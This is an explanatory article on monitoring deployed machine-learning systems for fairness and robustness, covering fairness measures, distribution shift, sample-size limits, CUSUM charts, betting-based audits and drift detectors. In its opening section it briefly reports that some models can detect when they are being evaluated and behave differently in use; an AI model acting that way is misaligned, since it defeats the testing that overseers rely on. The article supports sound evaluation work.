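# Monitoring fairness and robustness after an AI system is released, and tracing harms to their causes

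## Why fairness and robustness can change after a system is released

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring an artificial intelligence (AI) system after an organisation has started using it. Most of these systems contain a machine-learning model, a mathematical function that developers fit to past examples so that it turns inputs (such as a patient's age and test results) into a prediction (such as the chance of a complication). Before release, developers test the model on examples they did not use to fit it. The results describe one version of the model on one set of data. The people, the conditions and the model can all change afterwards, so the main question is whether measurements made in development predict what happens in use.

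There are good reasons to doubt that tests before release reliably predict how a system will behave in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops on monitoring that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Testing before release happens mostly in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Many current systems give different outputs for the same input, and some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Practitioners also described trouble setting a baseline (a value measured during development, with which later values are compared), and the true outcomes often arrive late or not at all. The 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concluded that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance,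 according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*.

Nobody can test every situation before release, so *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring as a way to continue testing once a system is in use. Across the 136 works it reviewed, ensuring fairness made up only 3.3 per cent of the monitoring goals recorded, compared with 18.8 per cent for detecting a loss of performance. Practice may be further behind than research. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9 per cent of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

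### Measuring fairness

To check for unequal treatment, an analyst groups people by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or nationality, and compares the groups on some measure. The difference between two groups is the fairness gap in that measure. Choosing the measure is the hard part. Suppose a clinic uses a model to flag people for a follow-up examination, and later learns who really had the disease. Here are invented counts for 1,000 people in each of two groups, in the layout that statisticians call a confusion matrix:

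| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Ill, not flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy, flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Healthy, not flagged | 400 | 640 |

The common measures all come from these eight numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of the group that is ill | 50% | 20% |
| Accuracy | share of the group classified correctly | 80% | 80% |
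| Sensitivity | among ill people, the share flagged | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | among healthy people, the share flagged | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | among all people in the group, the share wrongly flagged | 10% | 16% |
| Flag rate | among all people in the group, the share flagged | 50% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | among flagged people, the share who are ill | 80% | 50% |

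The model has the same error rates in both groups. Yet a member of group B is more likely to undergo a needless examination, because a larger share of group B is healthy and can be flagged by mistake. Half of the flags in group B are false alarms, compared with a fifth in group A. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the usual names for the competing fairness standards. Equalized odds means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, demographic parity means equal flag rates, and predictive parity means equal positive predictive values. The clinic's model meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity.

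Most models produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and someone picks a threshold above which a person is flagged. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed frequencies. In each group, about 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 should turn out to be ill.

These standards conflict as a matter of arithmetic. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that for any model and any group with base rate p,

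false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity,

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Suppose the clinic wants a flag to mean the same thing in both groups, with a PPV of 80 per cent, and wants to keep sensitivity at 80 per cent. For group A the formula gives a false positive rate of 20 per cent. For group B it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5 per cent. No cleverness in the modelling removes that difference. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the two exceptions, which are equal base rates and a model that separates the outcomes perfectly. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises a broader result: when base rates differ, no two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration can hold together for a useful but imperfect model.

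An organisation can remove one inequality between groups by introducing another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. If both groups share one threshold, the false positive rate is higher in the 50 per cent group, wherever that threshold is set. Lowering the other group's threshold to 0.30 equalises the two rates at about 27 per cent, but the system then flags members of that group at a lower predicted risk. Which inequality matters most depends on the decision. In a screening test, the worst error may be a missed case, while in a detention decision, a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. A monitor therefore has to choose a measure first, and two monitors who choose different measures can accurately report opposite trends for the same system.

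### Measuring robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or conditions differ from those in its tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance should hold up (such as accuracy or sensitivity) and under which changes (such as blurred images, misspelt words or a new brand of scanner). Developers then measure the finished model on ordinary test data as a baseline, alter the inputs in the chosen way, measure again, and compare the drop in performance with a tolerance. The tolerance should be tighter where errors do more harm, as in clinical decisions.

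Some alterations to inputs imitate natural conditions, such as sensor noise or bad lighting. Others are adversarial, meaning that the tester changes an input to mislead the model, as an attacker would. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 28 free tools for such tests and found that only five were still active on 21 January 2026, counting a tool as active if anyone had contributed code in the previous 180 days. An inactive tool may still work, but it will lack any attacks devised since its last update.

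Passing one robustness test also gives limited assurance that a model will pass another. According to *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), better performance under one type of shift does not reliably transfer to others, so a model hardened against image noise may still fail on a population that was rare in its training data. A test that reports a single average can also miss effects on fairness. For example, poor lighting may reduce accuracy far more for one group than for another, in which case the fairness gap between them should stay stable as conditions change.

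### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) credits Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues with formalising three mechanisms of distribution shift in 2009. Below, X stands for the inputs, Y for the outcome, and P(Y | X) for the probability of the outcome given the inputs.

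Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, an app that estimates walking times might gain a larger share of users over seventy, while people that age walk as fast as before. Its estimates may get worse overall, because the developers had few older walkers in their data and the app was always inaccurate for them.

Label shift is a change in base rates, P(Y), while the inputs typical of each outcome, P(X | Y), stay the same. A person with a cough is more likely to have influenza in January than in July, though influenza causes the same symptoms in both months.

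Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y given inputs X. For example, a message that begins "your parcel is waiting" is probably genuine until fraudsters start using the phrase, after which the same message is probably a scam.

These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a label shift also changes P(Y | X). For example, a cough is better evidence of influenza in January, when influenza is more common, than in July. By convention, this still counts as label shift as long as P(X | Y) stays the same. Terminology also varies. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses "label shift" for a change in how common the true outcomes are, whereas Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions, which an engineer can observe without knowing any true outcomes.

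The usual test hides these changes because developers often shuffle their data and hold back a random part, so the training and test examples come from the same years and places. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* points to WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks built on naturally occurring shifts, where models that had passed random-split tests could do substantially worse.

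Fairness measures do not all react to a shift in the same way. Asiaee and Aryan worked out what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups while P(X | Y) stays the same within each group. If the disease rate in the clinic example doubles from 20 to 40 per cent in group B, the unchanged model still flags 80 per cent of ill people and 20 per cent of healthy ones, so it now flags 320 + 120 = 440 people in that group instead of 320. The gap in flag rates between the groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 6, and the positive predictive value in group B rises from 50 to 73 per cent. If the disease had instead become rarer in group B, the gaps in flag rate and positive predictive value would both have widened.

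They show that, in general, equalized odds still holds exactly after such a shift, while a useful model cannot satisfy demographic parity both before and after it unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. This seems to support monitoring error rates, but the guarantee depends on ill people presenting as they did when the developers collected their data. If the extra cases are milder, or doctors begin to examine people earlier, sensitivity can change as well.

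### How a correct test result stops being true

The people a system serves may change after its release, for example when a bank opens its service to students or a hospital takes over a clinic in another town. In *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview participant described a model that did very well on one group and then failed on others.

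Circumstances can also change while the people a system is used on stay the same. The same study lists new treatment guidelines and a switch of laboratory hardware among the ordinary events that can make a hospital's predictions fail. A similar but less noticeable problem arises when an organisation computes an output once and keeps using it. For example, a bank might set a credit limit in January and still apply it in November, after the customer has lost a job. The model and its recorded inputs have not changed, so a monitor that checks only those would not detect the problem.

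Model updates can also change fairness and robustness. An update is any change to a released model, from recalibrating its scores to replacing it. Earlier test results describe the old version, and an update can raise average performance by helping a large group while hurting a small one. The organisation that uses the system may have little control over when updates happen. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that it is hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, describe the opposite problem, where a licence forbids a hospital to recalibrate a commercial model that has gone wrong.

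An unchanged model can perform differently when people use it in a new way. Davis and colleagues followed a model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. They tracked the number needed to screen, which is how many flagged patients staff must assess to find one true case (1 divided by the positive predictive value). In the first year the monthly median was 19. From February 2021 it was 136, so the share of flags that were correct fell from about 5 per cent to under 1 per cent. The hospital had begun to apply the model to a much broader set of patients. Within the original population the figure was still only 22, so the early measurements had predicted performance quite well for that group but poorly for other patients. The role a system plays in staff decisions can also change. *ECHO* (2025)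 notes that systems meant to assist a human decision often end up making it.

The hardest changes to interpret come from the system's own decisions. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as likely to return within a month, and 50 of them would in fact return. Nurses telephone all 100 and prevent 30 of those returns. The records now show 20 returns among 100 flags, so the model's positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who return, appears to have fallen from 50 to 20 per cent because the nurses acted on the flags. A model retrained on these records will be fitted to data in which high-risk patients look safe. If the nurses reach one group more easily than another, the apparent fairness gap changes too. Lending has a different problem. A bank never learns which of the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot compute its false positive rate.

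Davis and colleagues found this ambiguity in real data from a second model at Vanderbilt, which predicts readmission. In the last year of their study, the ratio of observed to expected readmissions seemed to drift downwards, which could mean that care had improved or that the predictions had become too high. *AI as an intervention* concludes more generally that nobody can guarantee a static model will keep improving outcomes, because populations change and the tool itself alters outcomes.

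A change in the data seldom shows which of these things has happened. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies, gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. A sudden drop in page visits by younger users sets off an alert. If a marketing campaign has temporarily brought in older shoppers, the right response is to wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone has changed the format of a data table, an engineer needs to repair the feed, and the model can stay as it is. The survey also stresses that many shifts do no harm and that some failures produce no visible shift.

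### What an average can hide

Overall accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. For example, if a model is right for 90 per cent of the 8,000 people in group A and 90 per cent of the 2,000 in group B, its overall accuracy is 90 per cent.

| | At release | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, correct | 7,200 of 8,000 (90%) | 7,400 of 8,000 (92.5%) |
| Group B, correct | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 1,600 of 2,000 (80%) |
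| Overall, correct | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) |

A gain of 2.5 percentage points in the larger group has cancelled a loss of 10 in the smaller one, so overall accuracy is unchanged even though a fairness gap of 12.5 points has opened between them. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, its accuracy could fall by 20 points and lower overall accuracy by only one point, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

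Overall accuracy can also change while accuracy within each group stays the same. If a model is right for 95 per cent of group A and 85 per cent of group B, and group B grows from 20 to 40 per cent of users, overall accuracy falls from 93 to 91 per cent.

Recent work on clinical AI treats the first problem as an ongoing risk. *TRIAGE* warns that stable overall metrics can hide drift within vulnerable populations, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* makes the same point about patient subgroups. Fairness drift is a change in a fairness gap after release, whether the gap widens or narrows. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) attribute it to shifts that differ between groups or to the process of updating the model.

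### Where in the lifecycle the failures enter

A failure that appears when a system is in use may have begun much earlier. A system's life runs from the choice of a problem through data, labels, training and testing to release, use and updates. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identified six sources of harm across most of these stages.

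Historical bias can enter when developers choose a problem, because the world may already contain an inequality that a perfectly accurate model would reproduce. In 2018, women led 5 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. Whether an image search for "CEO" should match that figure cannot be settled by testing the model's accuracy.

Data have representation bias when the developers' sample leaves out part of the population the system will be used on. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, came from the United States and 1 per cent from China. A sample can also become unrepresentative over time. Data that described Boston well thirty years ago may not describe it now. Labels can introduce measurement bias, because the recorded outcome is often a proxy for the one that matters. Arrests are commonly used as a proxy for crimes, so a change in policing can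 look like a change in crime, and monitoring that treats arrests as the true outcome will repeat the error.

During training, developers may fit a single model to groups for whom the same inputs mean different things, as when a disease progresses differently in women and men (aggregation bias). Testing can miss these problems if the test set has the same gaps as the training set, or if the chosen measure does not suit the decision (evaluation bias). Developers also tend to set the decision threshold around this point, and a threshold that balances errors well at one base rate may balance them badly at another.

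Once a model is released, it receives live data, and missing values, mismatched formats and broken feeds can corrupt inputs that were clean in development. Leest and colleagues call this unnatural drift, to distinguish it from changes in the world. While the system is in use, populations, base rates and meanings shift. Deployment bias also appears at this stage, when people use or interpret the system in ways that do not suit it. When developers update the system, they collect new data from a world that its earlier decisions have helped to shape.

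Knowing the stage matters because the same symptom can need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more pictures of women, and the gap narrows. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable, so he too gathers more records of female candidates. This doesn't help, because his labels are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates, and the new records carry the same prejudice as the old ones.

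## How a monitor tells a real change from chance

A measured fairness gap varies from month to month even when the system hasn't changed, because the sample of people differs each month. To separate real changes from this sampling noise, a monitor needs the measurements made in development and in use to be comparable.

### Carrying a development measurement into live use

The live measurement should match the development measurement in everything except the data. Suppose developers measured sensitivity with a threshold of 0.3, and the hospital flags patients above 0.5. Sensitivity in use will probably be below the baseline from the first day, though neither the model nor the patients have changed. Similarly, a gap between patients over and under 65 is not a reliable guide to the gap between patients over and under 75. The outcome definition should match too. If a model predicts readmission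 within 30 days, the analyst has to leave out anyone discharged in the last 30 days, or flagged patients who have yet to be readmitted will be counted as false positives.

The baseline also needs a margin of uncertainty, because developers estimated it from a sample. A gap of 3 percentage points measured on 200 cases is much less certain than the same gap measured on 20,000.

For each prediction, the organisation should log the date, the model version, the score, the threshold, the decision and the person's group, then add the true outcome once it is known. Without the version, nobody can check whether a jump in March coincided with an update. Recording what staff did is also useful, since their actions can change the outcome. Group membership is often the hardest item to get, as with race in the housing advertisements discussed later.

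### How many cases a fairness gap needs

Suppose two groups of patients use a model that detects a disease. One group has 600 cases a month and the other has 60, and the model's sensitivity is 0.80 in both. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n).

- For the larger group it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 600), or 1.6 percentage points.
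- For the smaller group it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60), or 5.2 points.
- For the gap between them it is √(1.6² + 5.2²), or 5.4 points.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap measured in one month is uncertain by about plus or minus 11 points. The monitor could easily show the smaller group doing 8 points worse even when the model works equally well for both groups.

Suppose sensitivity in the smaller group really falls by 5 points. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change, and statisticians often aim for 80 per cent. With a test at the 5 per cent level, this requires the change to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error must shrink from 5.4 points to about 1.8. Standard errors shrink in proportion to the inverse square root of the amount of data, so this would take 9.2 months of data. In that time the model would miss about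 28 extra cases in the smaller group.

That figure assumes the analyst knows the baseline exactly. If the baseline comes from a test set the size of one month's data, its standard error is 5.4 points, and no amount of live data will give 80 per cent power to detect a 5-point change. If the baseline and the live data contribute equal uncertainty, each needs more than 18 months' worth of cases.

Because the smaller group accounts for 91 per cent of the variance (the square of the standard error), even unlimited data on the larger group would only cut the wait from 9.2 months to 8.4. The size of the change matters much more. A 10-point fall takes a little over two months to detect, and a 2.5-point fall takes about three years.

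Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built this arithmetic into a tool for auditing clinical risk models. They tested it on simulated patients for 16 diseases, whom they grouped in 15 ways, such as by income, race or age. For each grouping they calculated the smallest gap that the audit could reliably detect:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of true cases in the smallest group and p is a reference rate, which they set at 0.30. Age groups differed by 11 points on average, and the gap was statistically significant in none of the 16 diseases. But the smallest age group had only 30 true cases, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points. The audit could not show that the model was fair across ages. In 12 of the 15 groupings, the observed gap was smaller than the minimum detectable one.

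The formula is only a rough guide. The gap between areas of different deprivation was also below its calculated minimum, yet it was significant for all 16 diseases. One likely reason is that the formula uses only the smallest group, while the largest gap may lie between two bigger ones. Even so, Roy and colleagues sensibly recommend printing the minimum detectable gap beside every measured gap.

### Why testing every month raises false alarms

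A test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm when nothing has changed. If an analyst runs it on each month's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent over a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and 84 per cent over three years. An analyst who tracks ten independent gaps has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

An alarm is also poor evidence of a real change. In the example with 600 and 60 cases, a real 5-point change would trigger the monthly test only about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has changed.

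A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 12 monthly tests, the permitted rate for each test drops from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. This keeps the chance of a false alarm during the year below 5 per cent. However, the measured gap must then move by about 15.5 points in a single month to raise an alarm, compared with 10.6 without the correction.

Pooling all the data collected so far and retesting it each month, which statisticians call peeking, does not solve the problem. The pooled estimate keeps fluctuating, so an analyst who checks often enough will eventually find a significant result by chance and stop there. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) ran an ordinary test on one batch after another of credit, income and health insurance data. Without a correction, false positives rose far above the intended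 rate. Halving the permitted error rate with each new batch mostly fixed this but made the test slow to find real unfairness.

### Cumulative sum charts

A monthly test discards what earlier months showed. Four months in a row with a slightly raised gap are more suspicious than one, but each of them may pass the test. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. With S for the measured gap at time t, μ for the baseline, κ for an allowance and h for the alarm threshold, the rule is:

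Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (Sₜ − μ) − κ), with an alarm when Cₜ ≥ h.

At each step, the monitor takes the new gap, subtracts the baseline and the allowance, and adds the result to the running total. If the total would fall below zero, it resets to zero, so a long run of good months cannot offset later bad ones. Here is an invented example with a baseline gap of 2 points, an allowance of 1 and an alarm threshold of 8:

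| Month | Measured gap | Gap minus baseline and allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | +3 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | +1 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | +4 | 10, alarm |

This version detects only a widening gap, so detecting a narrowing one requires a second chart with the signs reversed. Other detectors, such as the adaptive windowing used on the surgical models in the next section, don't need a fixed baseline.

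Choosing h means trading false alarms against delay. For the groups with 600 and 60 cases, a standard approximation gives the following averages for a 5-point widening, with an allowance of 2.5 points and a baseline known exactly:

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the change |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 20 months | about 4 months |
| 14 points | 5 years | about 6 months |
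| 17 points | 10 years | about 7 months |

A separate test each month, set to give one false alarm in five years, would take about nine months on average to detect the same change. CUSUM is faster because it accumulates evidence across months, though by chance it can still take much longer than its average.

Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in their simulated patients. They compared patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) with those who had commercial insurance, and tracked the larger of the gap in sensitivity and the gap in false positive rate. They did 48 runs, one for each of 16 diseases in each of three simulated cohorts. Each run had 40 windows of 1,200 patients, and the first eight windows served as the baseline. At window 20, they made the model start missing more true cases in the disadvantaged group. They set h as a multiple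 of the gap's standard deviation in the baseline windows.

| Multiple | Changes detected | Mean delay when detected | False alarms | Average run between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 windows |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 windows |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 windows |

With a delay of 2.5 windows, the degraded model scores about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The mean delays make the stricter thresholds look better than they are, because they leave out the changes that the monitor never detected.

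These averages combine very different results across cohorts. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. That second cohort had the noisiest baseline, so the rule set its alarm threshold highest. This made the monitor least sensitive where the change was already hardest to see. An organisation that tunes its threshold on one population may therefore get quite different error rates on another. The study covered only three cohorts, so it cannot show how common this is. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false alarm rate in advance and calibrating the threshold on data from the population where the model will run.

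CUSUM can also compare a gap with a fixed limit, which shows whether the gap is acceptable rather than whether it has changed from a baseline. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a limit of 10 percentage points for the gap in flag rates. The study covered eight evaluations in areas including criminal justice, lending, health care and education, with 21 combinations of model and domain. Narla first tried to narrow each model's gap by setting a separate decision threshold for each group. A CUSUM monitor then ran from the simulated release, adding up any excess above 11 points (the limit plus an allowance of 1) and raising an alarm when the total passed 10. Partway through, Narla moved each gap 60 per cent of the way back to its original size.

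The monitor flagged nine of the 21 combinations within two steps of release, because the separate thresholds had never brought the gap under the limit. It flagged five more only after the simulated shift, seven or eight steps in. It never flagged the remaining seven. In one of these, a model of student performance, the gap grew from 1 point to about 13, but the excess was too small to reach the alarm threshold before the simulation ended.

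Narla warns that these groups do not show which domains are more fragile in practice. The size of each shift was set as a share of the earlier correction, so a model whose gap had narrowed a lot also received a large simulated relapse. The evidence for detecting a relapse is also narrower than the eight evaluations suggest, because two of them used the same law school records and all five late detections came from those records.

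Some of the early alarms also reflect very small groups. Narla measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups without setting a minimum group size, and the criminal justice test set included one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. In the census data, one model had a gap of 37 points after the correction, but the gap fell to 8 points, within the limit, once Narla dropped groups with fewer than 30 test records.

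### Testing by betting

CUSUM will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. An auditor who intends to accuse a company of discrimination may want a guarantee that the chance of ever raising a false alarm is small, however often the auditor looks at the data. Chugg and colleagues provide this guarantee by treating the audit as a series of bets.

A sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round the auditor draws one person from group A and one from group B. Let a be 1 if the model flags the person from A and 0 if it does not, and let b be the same for the person from B. The sceptic's wealth changes as follows:

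new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × (a − b)).

The stake λ lies between −1 and 1, and the sceptic must choose it before seeing the round's result. With a stake of 0.2, her wealth grows by 20 per cent if the model flags only the person from A, shrinks by 20 per cent if it flags only the person from B, and otherwise stays the same. If the flag rates are equal, a − b averages zero and no staking strategy makes a profit on average. The chance of her wealth ever reaching 1/α is then at most α, a result called Ville's inequality. For a 5 per cent error rate, the auditor declares the model unfair when the sceptic's wealth reaches 20.

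In the clinic example from the previous section, the model flagged 50 per cent of group A and 32 per cent of group B. The best constant stake is 0.36, and with it the sceptic's wealth would reach 20 after a little over 90 pairs on average. In practice she does not know the gap, so the method of Chugg and colleagues adjusts the stake as results come in, and reaching 20 takes longer. To test sensitivity instead of flag rates, the auditor draws only people who truly have the outcome.

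The expected time to detect a true gap of Δ is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap makes the audit about four times as long. If the gap opens only after some time, the expected delay from that point follows the same pattern. Eventual detection is guaranteed only if the gap stays open, so a gap that closes again may go undetected.

Few models have a gap of exactly zero, and with enough data this test would reject almost all of them. The auditor can instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance ε. The sceptic splits her money between two games, one for each direction of unfairness, and subtracts ε from the difference in each round. The detection time now depends on 1/(Δ − ε)². With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 6 points takes at least 25 times as long to detect as a gap of 10.

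Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found the same difficulty with another method in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*. Their auditor can query a model only a limited number of times. After each answer, the auditor measures how well the data fit the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance and how well they fit the best explanation with a gap within it. The logarithm of the ratio of these two fits is the running score. A high score indicates a violation, a low score indicates compliance, and if the score is in between, the auditor queries again. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the auditor often used every allowed query without reaching a verdict. Audits of sensitivity also needed more data than audits of flag rates, because sensitivity is measured only on people who have the outcome. Unlike the betting test, this method has no exact guarantee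 on its error rate, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues describe its stopping boundaries as working rules.

An inconclusive result is useful if the auditor reports it as inconclusive. A regulator that sets a tolerance of 5 points should expect inconclusive results for many models with gaps of 4 or 6 points.

### Monitors that update after every decision

A runtime monitor, an idea from software verification, is a small program that runs beside a system and produces a new estimate of its fairness, with an interval, after each event. The estimate indicates how large a gap is, which an alarm does not. The monitor needs no access to the system's code or training data, so an outside watchdog could run one.

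Monitoring is hard mainly because the system's own decisions can change the quantity being measured. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues explain their solution in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) with a coin whose bias shifts by a known amount after each toss, up after heads and down after tails. A plain average of the tosses would mix many different biases, so the monitor first subtracts from each toss the total shift before it. It then averages the results to estimate the original bias and adds the known shifts back to estimate the current one.

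One test of the monitor used simulated lending. A borrower who repays gains one point of credit score, which raises the average of a group of N people by 1/N, and a borrower who defaults loses one point. The monitor tracked the difference in average credit score between two groups without knowing how the lender chose its borrowers. A lender that maximised its own reward produced a smaller long-run difference than one that gave creditworthy applicants in both groups an equal chance of a loan, so passing a fairness test on individual decisions did not predict the long-run effect. Each update of the monitor took about 3 microseconds, compared with 28 microseconds in a second simulation, which involved sending inspectors to places where incidents occur.

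The monitor doesn't need a model of the system, but it does need a rule for how each event changes the group average, which Henzinger and colleagues call a change function. The rule is exact in their simulation, but a real credit score also depends on other lenders, lost jobs and revisions to the scoring formula. If the rule leaves these out, the monitor's estimates will become less accurate over time.

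These intervals can also be wide, because they hold for any sample size and do not assume that errors follow a bell curve. For one month of the example, with 600 and 60 cases, a standard bound of this type gives plus or minus 25 points, while the usual approximation gives plus or minus 11.

The 2023 guarantee applies to each moment separately, so the problem of repeated testing returns. If each interval has a 95 per cent chance of being right, some will be wrong over a long run. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that on an endless run such a monitor will almost surely be wrong at least once. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, therefore also offer intervals that have a chosen probability of all being correct. These intervals are wider, and they depend on a different assumption, that the process is a Markov chain,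 in which the chances of each next event depend only on the current state and stay fixed over time. This assumption suits a system that may be unfair but is not changing.

Every monitor needs some assumption like this. Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can estimate every kind of fairness under every pattern of change. For example, if a coin lands tails every time until some unknown toss and heads every time after it, nobody can work out its long-run average from the early tosses.

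### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

True outcomes often arrive late, but a model's scores are available at once. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, propose comparing the distribution of scores between groups. They sort each group's scores from low to high and cut them into the same number of equal-sized bins, such as tenths. For each bin b:

disparity in bin b = average score of group 1 in bin b − average score of group 2 in bin b.

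The monitor compares these values with the ones from the training data. Bins can show differences that an average hides. Suppose the lower half of group 1 averages 0.2 and the upper half 0.6, while the halves of group 2 average 0.3 and 0.5. Both groups average 0.4 overall, but the disparity (group 1 minus group 2) is −0.1 in the lower half and +0.1 in the upper half.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the measure on a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day they introduced a data error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which cut her predicted salary by $20,000. The disparity went from $156 to −$8,677, then returned to normal when they removed the error on the third day. The size of the fall is hard to explain, because they list a fifth of job seekers as postgraduates, which would imply a fall of about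 $4,000. They also used a single bin, so the test did not show the benefit of using several.

They compared this with two conventional measures, both based on the shares of men and women predicted to earn more than a cut-off salary. The difference between the shares never reached its alarm level of 20 percentage points at any of the three cut-offs they tried, and the ratio of the shares fell below its alarm level of 0.8 at only one. The alarm levels explain these misses more than the measures do. At a cut-off of $100,000, the difference moved by about 9 points in a day, many times the sampling error with 10,000 people of each sex. A monitor that compared the difference with the previous day's would have caught the error.

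The main weakness of the score-based measure is that it cannot show whether a disparity is a mistake. If one group becomes ill more often, an accurate model should give that group higher risk scores. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recommend using the score-based measure alongside measures that require outcome data.

Many commercial monitors track only a model's inputs (see the section on hospital alerts). Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often five such detectors raise false alarms. Each compared a daily batch of records with a fixed reference set from a public dataset on adults' incomes. Singh simulated 30 days with no drift, varied the batch size from 50 to 500 records, and repeated everything five times. A separate simulation gradually raised the recorded ages by up to 20 years.

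| Detector | What it compares | False alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | False alarm days in 30, batches of 200 | Days with an alarm during a 20-year shift in age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | share of records in each of ten ranges | 30.0 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | largest distance between cumulative distributions | 0.4 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | density of all inputs together | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
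| Adversarial validation | whether a classifier can tell new records from old | 3.0 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | all inputs together, through a similarity function | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% |

The population stability index, a common choice in credit scoring, raised an alarm every day with batches of 50 records because its alarm level was fixed at 0.2. With 50 records spread over ten ranges, chance alone produces an index of about 0.18 for each input, so at least one input will usually exceed 0.2. The false alarms disappeared with batches of 300 or more. In fairness monitoring, this matters most for small groups, which may take weeks to supply 300 records.

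The other counts are less informative about live systems. A single test run daily at the 5 per cent level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, so the 0.2 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is surprisingly low. Singh also drew the daily batches from the reference data, which removes the weekly and seasonal variation that real monitors face. In the text, Singh credits the Bonferroni correction with a large drop in false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so its effect is unclear.

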